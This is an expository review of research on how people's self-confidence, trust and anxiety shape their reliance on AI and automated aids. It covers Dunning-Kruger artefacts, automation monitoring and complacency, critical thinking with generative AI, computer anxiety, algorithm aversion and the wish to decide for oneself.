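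Two of the results do not fit that explanation well. The overestimators were the worst at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, although overconfidence should help with that. People who estimated their scores correctly did worse than those who guessed too low, although they should have done better if accurate self-knowledge is best.

He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessment. Between the two sets of questions, about half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that gave them the right answers and explained any mistakes they had made. The AI was right on two of the four questions.

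Of the people who took the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. The overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, and they switched to the AI's answer in 36% of the cases where they should have, up from 24%. None of the improvements in their accuracy or reliance met the study's threshold for statistical significance, which was strict because the study tested several hypotheses.

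After the tutorial, the underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and the share of right answers they kept when the AI was wrong fell from 72% to 30%. He and colleagues suggest that these people discovered they were better than they had thought and became overconfident, or that they lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. Participants' average trust in the AI barely changed, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But the tutorial may not have caused the decline at all.

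### Is the Dunning-Kruger effect a statistical artefact?

He and colleagues interpret their results in terms of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning attributed it to the fact that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes. He and colleagues found this pattern too, with 46 of the 63 lowest scorers overestimating themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 highest scorers.

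Luck alone can produce this pattern. If everyone has the same two-in-three chance of answering each of six questions correctly, everyone might sensibly guess that they got four right. With that guess, people who are unlucky and score less than four become overestimators, while those who are lucky and score five or six become underestimators.

| Group after the first six questions | Share of people | Accuracy on the first six | Expected accuracy on the next six |
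|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimators | 32% | 44% | 67% |
| Correct estimate | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Underestimators | 35% | 88% | 67% |

Everyone in this example is equally skilled and equally good at judging their own ability. Yet all of the lowest scorers overestimate their performance, and all of the highest scorers underestimate it. The two groups' scores differ only because of luck, so on the next six questions both groups move back to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

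The example reproduces much of what happened after the tutorial, without any tutorial. Overestimators improve and underestimators get worse. Among people who misjudged their first score, the average error falls by about a third, from 1.3 questions to 0.9. The error in He's experiment also fell by about a third. The before-and-after figures therefore cannot show that the tutorial helped or harmed anyone.

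To find out, one would have to compare underestimators who took the tutorial with those who did not, and do the same for overestimators. He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, and found no significant difference in accuracy on the second set. They suggest that the benefit to one group cancelled out the harm to the other. Alternatively, the tutorial may have had very little effect on either group.

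The link between overestimation and under-reliance has a similar problem. Participants estimated their scores after receiving the AI's advice, and following good advice raised their actual scores. Someone who rejected good advice for any reason, such as carelessness, would score lower and so be more likely to be classed as an overestimator. Under-reliance may therefore have put people in that group, rather than overconfidence causing them to under-rely.

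In the imaginary example, people's guesses are right on average, but the average person in the photograph study was overconfident by 10.6 points and the average estate agent by 43. Luck alone cannot explain overconfidence that large, because chance errors cancel out over a whole group.

People who are bad at a task can also actually overestimate themselves without being worse judges of themselves than anyone else. If everyone guesses that they are about 75% accurate, those who are right 60% of the time overestimate themselves and those who are right 90% of the time underestimate themselves. The hard-easy effect can arise in the same way. When people choose between relying on themselves and relying on an AI, a false belief about their own ability does the same harm whether it comes from being unusually poor at judging themselves or from a guess that anyone might make.

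*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on the limits of the Dunning-Kruger metaphor for AI users, argues that people may overrate or underrate themselves depending on the task, how the AI presents its answers and what they already believed about their skill. The paper cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read a fluent explanation may also think they understand the subject better than they do.

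Researchers can avoid much of the problem with luck by measuring people's ability on different cases from those used to measure their gain from AI. Caplin and colleagues used separate photographs, and Martin left out each patient in turn. Otherwise, one unusually poor assessment would make a radiologist look both less able and more improved by the AI. Caplin and colleagues also corrected for chance errors by repeatedly splitting the 80 photographs into two sets and comparing the results, which raised the estimated benefit of calibration from 1.35 to 1.84 points per standard deviation.

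Luck could distort the prediction about inequality more, because that prediction depends on less able people being worse calibrated. Caplin and colleagues measured ability and calibration on the same 80 photographs, so an overconfident person who made a few unlucky guesses would appear both less able and more overconfident than they were. Some of the extra reduction in inequality, from 34% to 61%, may therefore be an artefact too.

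## Do confident people monitor automation more carefully or less?

People who are confident they can spot a machine's mistakes seem to check it more, though the evidence is limited. Confidence in doing the task by hand has no clear effect on checking. People generally check a machine less when they trust it, and this effect is more consistent than that of either kind of confidence.

Using automation and checking it are separate decisions, and people can get either wrong. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, describes a doctor who fails to consult a diagnostic program that would have helped. Another doctor might consult the program and accept a wrong diagnosis without question. Researchers use the difference between people's trust in automation and their confidence in themselves to predict whether they will switch it on,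 but people who do may monitor it closely or hardly at all.

Complacency means checking a system too little because one assumes, without good reason, that it is working properly. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails is not necessarily complacent, since they may have better uses for their attention.

### Why confidence could work either way

Checking is worth the trouble when

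f × c × L > k

- f is the chance that the system has made a mistake.
- c is the chance that the person would find the mistake by checking.
- L is the cost of a mistake that they miss.
- k is the cost of checking.

Confident people may think they are good at finding mistakes, which raises their estimate of c and gives them a reason to check. They may also believe they could always step in and fix mistakes later, which lowers their estimate of L and gives them a reason to check less.

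Suppose a program makes a serious mistake in 5% of the accounts it prepares. Checking an account takes two minutes, and fixing a missed mistake takes 100. An accountant who expects to catch 60% of the mistakes expects each check to save three minutes of repair time on average, so checking is worthwhile. One who expects to catch only 30% expects to save 1.5 minutes, which is less than the check takes. An accountant who expects to catch 60%, but is sure of being able to fix any missed mistake in 50 minutes, also expects to save only 1.5 minutes.

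The accountants' choices depend on both their confidence in finding mistakes and their confidence in fixing them. A study that measures only one of these cannot establish how confidence in general affects checking.

### Confidence in keeping watch

In the NASA study *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) measured 30 people's confidence in their ability to keep watch. Despite the title, only six had a pilot's certificate. Another 20 were working towards a private licence, and four had experience only with a flight simulator game.

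Participants first spent half an hour watching pairs of lines flash on a screen 30 times a minute, and pressed a key whenever the lines were slightly taller than usual, which happened once a minute. They then rated their confidence in doing this task, and Prinzel divided them at the median into high and low self-efficacy groups. The two groups had detected the taller lines equally well, despite their difference in confidence.

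A week later, participants began four half-hour sessions of a simulation based on cockpit work. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, managed the fuel in several tanks, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. An automated system corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. The system corrected 14 of the 16 in every ten-minute period on the constant schedule, and alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next on the variable schedule.

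| | High self-efficacy | Low self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring score (from 0.5 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Handed the joystick task to the automation when workload was high | 0% | 87% |
| Average workload rating (out of 100) | 62.7 | 58.0 |

The monitoring score averages the share of failures a person caught and the share of false alarms they avoided. If both groups gave false alarms 2% of the time, for example, these scores would mean that the confident group caught 80% of the failures and the other group 50%. Scores were significantly lower for people with low self-efficacy on the constant schedule than for any other combination of confidence and schedule. Earlier experiments had also found that people monitor automation less well when its reliability never varies.

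Prinzel concluded that self-efficacy is a "double-edged sword" because it protected people from complacency but also led them to keep work they could have handed over. The evidence for the second effect is weaker. The confident group reported a higher workload but managed the fuel about as well as the others. Prinzel also writes that people with low self-efficacy monitored better than the confident group when workload was high, but does not report monitoring scores separately for high and low workload.

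The main result is also surprisingly strong. If the two groups were of equal size, the reported test statistic implies that their average monitoring scores differed by more than five standard deviations. A short questionnaire about confidence almost never separates people that well, so a larger study needs to confirm the size of the effect. The result also applies only to confidence in monitoring, because participants did not rate their ability to fly or to recover from a failure.

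### Searching luggage for weapons

Drzakowski found no such effect among 253 students who acted as airport security screeners. For 20 minutes, they looked at X-ray images of suitcases, 30% of which contained a gun or a knife, and decided whether to search or clear each one. An automatic detector could scan the image and show its result, but the student always made the final decision.

Drzakowski tried to change the students' confidence directly. After a practice round, half of them were told that they had been right 90% of the time and half that they had been right 45% of the time, whatever their real scores. This had a moderate effect: self-efficacy averaged 3.50 on a five-point scale in the first group and 3.20 in the second. Drzakowski also varied the detector. One version was right 85% of the time, while the other was right 65% of the time and often failed to give an answer.

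At first, students used the detector so little that there was hardly any monitoring to study. Drzakowski therefore made it scan every bag automatically for about half of the students. The results on use come from the 129 students who could choose whether to use the detector, and the results on monitoring come from the 124 whose bags were all scanned automatically. Drzakowski measured monitoring by how often students disagreed with the detector and by the share of its mistakes that they overruled.

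The coefficients below are standardised, so each is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating.

| Rating | Use of the detector | All disagreements | Mistakes overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task | 0.32 | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Trust after the task | 0.39 | −0.54 | −0.36 |
| Self-efficacy | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

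Self-efficacy did not predict how much students used or monitored the detector. Students who trusted the detector used it more and disagreed with it less. Those who liked it also used it more, with a correlation of .61, and monitored it less in an exploratory analysis.

The link between trust and monitoring is weaker than it looks, because only the trust that students reported afterwards predicted monitoring. Students who caught the detector making mistakes had good reason to trust it less by the end, so monitoring may have lowered trust, rather than low trust leading to more monitoring. The less reliable detector also made more mistakes for students to disagree with, which would strengthen the link between low trust and disagreement even if all students had been equally watchful.

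Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of checking, because a student could study an image carefully and agree with the detector, or disagree after a glance. Conscientious students, who might be expected to check more, did not disagree with the detector more often either.

One result hints that confident people may monitor automation less carefully. Students who had high self-efficacy and also trusted the detector disagreed with it least, as one would expect if they felt they could rely on it to screen the bags. This combined effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), and it was much weaker for the share of the detector's mistakes that students overruled (p = .55).

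The difference in tasks may explain why self-efficacy mattered in one experiment and not in the other. Prinzel's participants divided their attention between three jobs, whereas the students had nothing else to look at while the detector worked. Earlier research suggested that complacency develops mainly when people have several things to do at once. The students also learned after every bag whether they had been right, which could have given them a more accurate idea of their ability than the false feedback had. Drzakowski checked whether self-efficacy had an effect on use of the detector that faded over time, but the two were unrelated even in the first half of the task.

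### People watch what they distrust

The fourth experiment in Lee's thesis examined what information operators looked at while running the pasteurization plant. They monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray also found that high trust was associated with more use and less monitoring in their version of the plant.

Lee also analysed the order in which operators looked at things and found that certain patterns were associated with poor performance. An operator can therefore check often but badly, so counting checks alone may make an anxious operator look careful.

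Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, also measured use and monitoring separately. People drove a simulated car that let them do other things but sometimes required them to take back control. They trusted the car less, drove manually more often and watched it more when the risk was high than when it was low. Practice could explain some of this, since the low-risk drive came first. When the automation failed, people immediately monitored it more. The extra monitoring stopped as soon as the failure ended, but their trust took time to recover. How much they watched the car therefore depended on what was happening as well as on their general opinion of it.

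*Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, found that more trusting drivers paid more attention to displays inside the car, especially a tablet. The researchers suggest that very high trust may draw attention away from the displays drivers need for monitoring.

These studies concern trust in the machine, and a driver who trusts a car completely may be very sure or very unsure of their own abilities. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how drivers' moment-to-moment trust relates to their self-confidence. Confidence in monitoring is worth measuring separately from confidence in driving, because a good driver may still find it hard to watch a car drive itself for an hour.

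### Noticing that a machine has changed

People who monitor a system carefully should notice when it gets better or worse. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people judged the dominant colour of images with help from an automated aid whose accuracy changed over 300 trials. The aid's reliability influenced people's trust in it more when they were more confident in themselves. One would expect the opposite if confident people stopped paying attention.

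Overall, trust did not follow reliability well. It fell when the aid's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50%, but it also fell when accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose only in a second experiment, where accuracy improved from 70% to 100%.

Ability could explain why more confident people adjusted their trust more. Someone who gets no feedback can judge an aid only by how often it agrees with them. Let p be the person's accuracy and q the aid's, in a task with two possible answers, and suppose that they make mistakes independently:

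chance of agreeing = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a person is right 90% of the time and the aid's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, their agreement with the aid falls from 90% to 50%, which is easy to notice. For a person who is right 60% of the time, agreement falls only from 60% to 50%. Someone who is guessing will agree with the aid half the time however good it is. Confidence helps people detect a change only if their own answers are accurate enough to judge the aid by. People who are confident but wrong will blame the aid for their own mistakes.

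A follow-up gives less reason to think that people track reliability consciously. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used a similar task but had people answer once before seeing the aid's recommendation and again afterwards. Among the 80 participants they analysed, neither trust nor self-confidence changed significantly as the aid became more or less reliable. Yet when the aid contradicted them, participants tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined. These two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant alone.

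People could behave this way without noticing any change in the aid. A worse aid contradicts more answers that were initially right, and if people are surer of their right answers, they will keep more of them. Holland and colleagues did not test whether more confident people adjusted better, so the evidence for that finding still comes from the earlier experiments.

### Checking the work of generative AI

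*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of confidence and checking with generative AI, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used it at work. They described 936 real tasks and said they had thought critically while doing 59% of them.

For each task, participants rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how each kind related to the odds that a participant reported thinking critically, holding the other two constant.

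| Confidence in | Coefficient | Change in the odds for one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task without AI | 0.26 | 30% higher |
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 50% lower |
| Evaluating the AI's output | 0.31 | 36% higher |

If a person had a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 43%. One more point of confidence in doing the task alone would raise it from 60% to about 66%, and one more in evaluating the AI's output would raise it to about 67%. People's overall trust in generative AI made no difference once the statistical model included their confidence in it for the task.

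These results fit the formula for when checking is worthwhile. People who think the AI is good at a task expect fewer mistakes, while people who think they can evaluate its output expect to find more of them. Some participants gave reasons consistent with this. Of the 319, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI as a reason for not thinking critically, and 58 said its answers were hard to inspect, for example because they did not know enough about the subject. Others gave reasons unrelated to confidence, such as a sales representative who had a daily quota and no time to ponder the results.

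In this survey, "critical thinking" includes setting goals, improving prompts and adapting the AI's text, as well as checking its claims against outside sources, which 114 participants described. The survey therefore cannot show how much confidence affects checking in particular.

Participants also reported on their own thinking from memory, about tasks they had chosen. People who think well of their own work may rate themselves highly on both confidence and critical thinking. Lee and colleagues found that some participants confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically. All participants used generative AI at work at least once a week, and 72% were under 35. The researchers do not claim that confidence caused anyone to think more critically. The survey also does not show that people who thought less about an answer were wrong to do so, since the AI may have been good at those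 tasks.

Later work distinguishes between the three kinds of confidence. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) argues that confidence can go with more or less critical thinking, depending on whether people are confident in themselves, in the tool or in their judgement of the tool. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), people felt less confident in their ability to verify an AI's answer as problems became more complex, and only 59% thought they could do so for the complex ones.

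People who doubt their own judgement can still check AI output well if they know where to look. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a university student who had little confidence in evaluating AI output but looked up its data and citations in authoritative sources. Another student took agreement between different AI tools as a sign that an answer was right, which is a weak check because the tools may make the same mistake.

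### What people do when errors are present

Self-reported trust is a poor guide to whether people check automated systems. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked users of an AI system for reviewing research how far they trusted its summaries without further human checking. Answers averaged 3.02 out of 5, but the researchers declined to treat high ratings as evidence that users would skip the checks. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) recorded where drivers placed their hands around the time of a simulated collision alert and found a difference in trust between two groups that earlier research using ratings had not found.

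Some questionnaires do predict checking. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) developed a scale for how critically people use AI, then gave participants a fact-checking task with a chatbot. Those who scored higher judged more accurately what was true and tended to look for evidence beyond the chatbot, even though the researchers had told them they needed no other AI tools or search engines. However, the scale measures a habit of critical thinking, which people can have without much confidence in their ability.

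Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed steps from the AI's event plans, which allows a closer test of the role of confidence itself. In their first study, people's confidence in their own planning did not predict whether they included the missing step, but so few included it that the study could easily have missed an effect.

Their second study removed three steps from each plan and randomly assigned people to see the AI's advice or plan alone. People who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those who planned alone. People included about 5 percentage points more of the missing steps for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence, while confidence in the AI made no difference.

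Self-confidence helped just as much when there was no AI plan to check, so the result doesn't necessarily show that confident people check AI more carefully. The confident participants may have known more about planning events and written down the missing steps without noticing that the AI had left them out.

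## Why do some people refuse useful tools?

People may refuse a useful tool because they think they can do better without it, doubt that they could work it, fear it, or want to decide for themselves. Experiments provide good evidence for the first and last reasons. The evidence on the other two comes mainly from surveys, in which fear and low confidence are closely linked but neither is firmly linked to avoidance.

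### How to tell the reasons apart

Suppose someone can do a task alone or use a tool. As a simplification, they use the tool when

t × q − b > f + v

- b is how often they expect to be right alone, which reflects their manual self-efficacy.
- q is how often they expect the tool to be right if they operate it properly.
- t is the chance they give themselves of operating it properly, which reflects their technology self-efficacy. If they fail, they get no answer.
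- f is how unpleasant they find the tool, measured as the accuracy they would give up to avoid it.
- v is how much they value deciding for themselves, measured in the same way.

Someone who expects to be right 70% of the time alone and 85% with a tool will use it if they are sure they can work it, do not fear it and do not mind who decides. They may refuse it if any one of these conditions is not met.

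| Reason for refusing | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| High manual self-efficacy | b is 90%, so the tool seems 5 points worse | They use the tool after learning how often they are really right |
| Low technology self-efficacy | t is 80%, so the tool seems 2 points worse | They use it if a colleague operates it for them |
| Fear | f is 20 points, more than the 15 they would gain | They avoid it even after showing that they can work it |
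| Wish to decide | v is 20 points, more than the 15 they would gain | They also refuse to hand the task to a more capable person, but they welcome advice |

These tests are imperfect because one person can have several reasons at once. A colleague's help might also reassure someone who is afraid of pressing the wrong button.

Refusing is sometimes reasonable. The first person in the table should refuse if they really are right 90% of the time. The last person gives up 15 points of accuracy for something they value more, which is not a mistake if they know how much accuracy they are losing. People may also refuse because they enjoy the task, as a keen cook might refuse a machine that cooks well. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about handing tasks to AI agents in 45 situations from everyday life and work. People who expected automation to make a task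 less fulfilling wanted less automation.

### Measuring the fear of computers

Computer anxiety is unease or fear about using computers, now or in the future. Unlike someone with technophobia, a person with computer anxiety may use a computer all day while disliking it. A 1982 advertisement by the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, had the headline "Long lasting relief for Computer Anxiety". Academic work on the subject began at about the same time, according to *Computer anxiety* (Powell, 2013), a review of 276 articles from the 1990s and 2000s.

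Researchers used the first four scales below most often in those two decades. The last is a more recent scale for AI.

| Scale | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Raub | 1981 | Appreciation of computers, anxiety about using them, and their harm to society |
| Loyd and Gressard | 1984 | Liking for computers, confidence and anxiety |
| Heinssen, Glass and Knight | 1987 | Anxiety and confidence |
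| Marcoulides | 1989 | General anxiety and anxiety about equipment |
| Wang and Wang | 2019 | Anxiety about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its overlooked social risks, and humanlike AI |

Two of the older computer anxiety scales also measure confidence. If researchers add up all the answers, someone who doubts their ability can score as anxious without being afraid of computers. Some questions are also outdated. Powell found 17 articles from the 1990s that used Raub's scale but only one from the 2000s.

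The AI scale has 21 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives examples from each part. "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" is close to the older idea of computer anxiety, but even an enthusiastic user could agree with "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job." A high total score may therefore reflect discomfort with using AI, concern about its effects on society, or both. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis of studies that used this scale, notes that such anxiety may even benefit some people.

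### How common is it, and who has it?

According to Crabbe's doctoral thesis, *Computer Anxiety*, about a quarter of people surveyed have computer anxiety. Such figures depend on where researchers set the cutoff, because anxiety varies by degree and the scales have no natural threshold.

There is only weak evidence for the common picture of the technophobe as an older person, and usually a woman. Of the 80 articles on gender in Powell's review, 40 found more anxiety among women, 35 found no difference and five found more among men. Two-thirds of the studies of college students found no difference. Of the 40 articles on age, 16 found more anxiety among older people and 16 found no relationship. Studies of adults were more likely to find an effect of age in the 2000s than in the 1990s. These counts don't measure how large the differences were. In a meta-analysis, Rosen and Maguire concluded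 that people with computerphobia were equally likely to be male or female, and younger or older.

Recent surveys about AI have had similar results. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and found no reliable differences between age groups. Women were more suspicious of AI, for example of its use in secret surveillance, while men felt less comfortable interacting with it, but both differences were only about a fifth of a standard deviation. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* found that older teachers were slightly less anxious than younger ones (a correlation of −.16), and the correlation was stronger for anxiety about learning to use AI (−.28).

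Experience is more consistently linked to computer anxiety. About 80% of the 89 articles on the subject in Powell's review found that people with more computer experience were less anxious. Practice may have reduced their anxiety, or less anxious people may have used computers more.

Experience with AI does not seem to remove every kind of worry. In Uğur and Dursun's survey, people who used AI were more anxious about it in general than those who did not (averages of 3.82 and 3.60 out of 5). They were also more suspicious of it and more willing to learn about it. Among users, those with four or five years' experience worried more about losing jobs to AI than those with a year or less. People who know a technology well may find it easier to use but have more to worry about.

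Anxious people do not always avoid computers. In Powell's review, about 60% of the 23 articles on intention to use computers found that anxious people were less inclined to use them, and about 40% found no relationship. Some anxious people may have had to use a computer for work. Powell notes that few researchers had compared voluntary with compulsory use.

### Self-efficacy with computers and AI

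In Compeau and Higgins's 1995 measure of computer self-efficacy, people imagine doing a job with an unfamiliar software package. They answer yes or no to whether they could do it under each of ten conditions, such as having only the manual for reference, and then rate their confidence from 1 (not at all confident) to 10 (totally confident), according to Learning Lab's *Computer Self-Efficacy Measure*. The format follows Bandura's distinction between magnitude, which is how little help people think they need, and strength, which is how sure they are. The number of "yes" answers measures magnitude, and the ratings measure strength.

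Compeau and Higgins found that people with higher computer self-efficacy used computers more and felt less anxious about them. Powell later found 28 articles on self-efficacy and computer anxiety, and nearly all reported that people with lower self-efficacy were more anxious.

The same is true of AI. Among the university teachers, AI self-efficacy and AI anxiety correlated at −.59. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, a study of 1,482 students, found a correlation of −.425. The two ratings therefore share about 35% of their variation among the teachers and 18% among the students (the squares of the correlations).

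Some of this overlap comes from the survey questions. One part of the self-efficacy scale for teachers measures how comfortable they feel with AI, which is almost the opposite of anxiety. Anxiety about losing jobs correlated at −.30 with this part but only −.21 with confidence in technical skills. Researchers who want to know whether low self-efficacy causes fear need a measure of self-efficacy that leaves feelings out.

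Uğur and Dursun found that technology self-efficacy predicted lower AI anxiety after controlling for other attitudes (a standardised coefficient of −0.27). But people who were more confident with technology also tended to be more suspicious of AI (a correlation of .46), so someone can be confident using a tool without approving of it.

There is less evidence that self-efficacy affects whether people adopt AI. Users and non-users in Uğur and Dursun's survey did not differ significantly in technology self-efficacy, discomfort with interacting with AI, or technophobia, which the survey measured with statements such as "I avoid new technologies whenever possible". The groups were large enough that a difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations would have been statistically significant, so any differences in the sample were very small.

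Self-efficacy could still affect whether people use particular tools. The survey's questions were about technology in general, and Bandura expected general questions to predict specific behaviour poorly. Someone may be confident with phones and spreadsheets but not know how to get a useful answer from a chatbot. The survey also recorded only whether people used AI, so an anxious person who tried it once a month counted as a user.

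### How avoidance prevents practice

People who feel tense and unsure with a tool may give up before they learn that they can use it. If so, fear and low self-efficacy could sustain each other, as Bandura described for phobias.

Suppose two clerks receive the same scheduling program, which takes about ten attempts to learn. Both fail at the first two. One blames the unfamiliar menus, keeps trying and learns the program within a fortnight. The other takes the failures as proof of being bad with computers and goes back to a paper diary. A year later they differ greatly in skill as well as confidence, and the second clerk's low opinion of their ability is now accurate.

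Several findings in Powell's review fit this account. People whose first experience of computers was positive and relaxed tended to be less anxious later. In one study, people with low anxiety gained more computer self-efficacy than people with high anxiety. In another, the performance of highly anxious people improved if their anxiety fell and got worse if it rose.

But the cycle remains largely a theory, because researchers have rarely followed people long enough to see it. Nearly two-thirds of the 276 articles in Powell's review relied on a single survey, and only five followed people over time. A single survey can show that anxious people have less confidence and less practice, but not which came first.

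Making people use a technology they avoid may not solve the problem. Rosen and Maguire concluded that experience with computers was not enough to eliminate computerphobia, though psychological treatment had worked. Experience can include failures, and an anxious person who fails again has more reason to be afraid. A later section covers training for anxious users.

### Algorithm aversion

Even people who have no trouble using a tool may refuse it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose human forecasters over better algorithms. Participants in their experiments needed no skill to use the algorithm, because they only had to say which forecasts would count, so low technology self-efficacy cannot explain the results.

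In the first experiment, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course, using details from real applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer.

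People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This happened again in three other experiments, two of which used a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. People's average error was larger than the model's on both tasks, by 15% to 29% for the students and 90% to 97% for the states. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

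Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model (q in the formula above) but did not raise their confidence in themselves (b). In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged at least 3.04 out of 5 in the groups that had not seen its results and at most 2.63 in the groups that had. People's confidence in their own predictions did not differ significantly between the four groups.

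In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues changed self-confidence instead. All 206 participants saw both sets of results, but one randomly assigned group earned a dollar for every prediction within 20 percentiles of the right answer, a much easier target than five. As the hard-easy effect would predict, the easier target made people more confident in their own predictions (an average of 3.20, compared with 2.67 among the others) and less likely to choose the model. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, and choosing it would still have earned the people with the easier target more money.

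Neither confidence nor a wish to decide for oneself can fully explain these choices. Most people who were equally confident in themselves and the model chose themselves. In another experiment, people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, and those who had seen the model's results were still less willing to choose it. However, they chose it more often than people in the first experiment, whose alternative was their own predictions. One weakness in all this evidence is that participants rated their confidence only after choosing, as in Patton's warehouse experiment.

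In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to modify the forecasts gives people back some control, but it may also appeal to those who think they can correct the algorithm's mistakes. The finding therefore does not show whether people wanted control for its own sake.

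### Confident managers and confident workers

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, directly tested whether correcting people's beliefs about their own ability makes them use an algorithm. In their experiment, 754 people played managers. They first saw how 20 workers had performed on two short tests and on a "job" that combined them, then made 20 hiring decisions. In each, they saw two workers' test scores and gender and tried to pick the one who had done better at the job. They guessed how many they had got right and chose whether to let an algorithm make the decisions that determined their pay. One group learned their real score before choosing, and another saw the algorithm's formula.

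| Information before choosing | Share who delegated to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Their own score | 49.8% |
| The algorithm's formula | 32.2% |

In a study by Dargnies and colleagues, an algorithm chose the better worker 67% of the time and managers 56%. Explaining the algorithm to managers made no significant difference to how often they delegated to it, but telling them how well they had done raised delegation by nearly 16 percentage points. The researchers concluded that overconfidence causes managers to delegate too rarely.

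The experiment shows that information about one's own ability affects delegation, but overconfidence explains only part of the refusal. On average, managers thought they had got 11.5 decisions right and had really got 11.2. Only men overestimated themselves. The algorithm would have got about 13.4 right, well above even the managers' average estimate of their own score. Managers did not know the algorithm's accuracy, and many must have underrated it, wanted to decide for themselves, or both.

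The researchers' regression also implies that feedback raised delegation by about 13 points among managers who had guessed their score exactly, by about 27 points among those who had overestimated it by four, and by close to zero among those who had underestimated it by four. One would expect this pattern if confidence drives the choice. But most of the average effect also appeared in managers who had guessed correctly. They may have been unsure of their guess, or may not have thought about how poor a score of 11 out of 20 is until they saw it.

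Another 744 people played the workers and chose whether a manager or the algorithm would decide if they got the job. About 47% chose the algorithm. Confidence had the opposite effect on workers, who were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm for every additional 10% of other workers they thought they had outperformed. Their actual test scores did not predict their choice. Confident workers may have expected the algorithm to select them on merit, whereas confident managers thought they could do its job themselves.

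Some workers had good reason to avoid the algorithm, although it was more accurate than the managers. Women did better at the job than men with the same test scores, so the algorithm subtracted about a third of a point from men's predicted performance and always chose the woman when a man and a woman had equal scores. Managers also tended to favour women, but less strongly, so a man who wanted the job could reasonably prefer a manager. When the researchers removed gender from the algorithm, the share of workers who chose it rose to 59%, with a similar rise among men and women. Some women therefore seem to have disliked a rule that helped them, or not realised that it helped them.

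### The wish to decide for oneself

People who refuse an algorithm may be just as unwilling to hand the decision to another person. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran one experiment on hiring and another on forecasting, and asked each participant how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants underused both, even when they knew both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

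Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that what looks like algorithm aversion may be mostly a preference for making one's own decisions. Participants underused both the human and the algorithm, whereas they should have preferred the human if distrust of machines were the main obstacle. Overconfidence could also explain this result, if participants did not fully believe they were worse at the task. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask participants how many decisions they expected each agent to get right. Those who expected to do worse but still kept the task would be giving up accuracy for autonomy.

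In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp found that a majority of people value being able to choose even when it brings them no other benefit. A substantial minority would rather not choose. This minority might hand decisions to a machine too readily, for reasons unrelated to doubt about their own ability.

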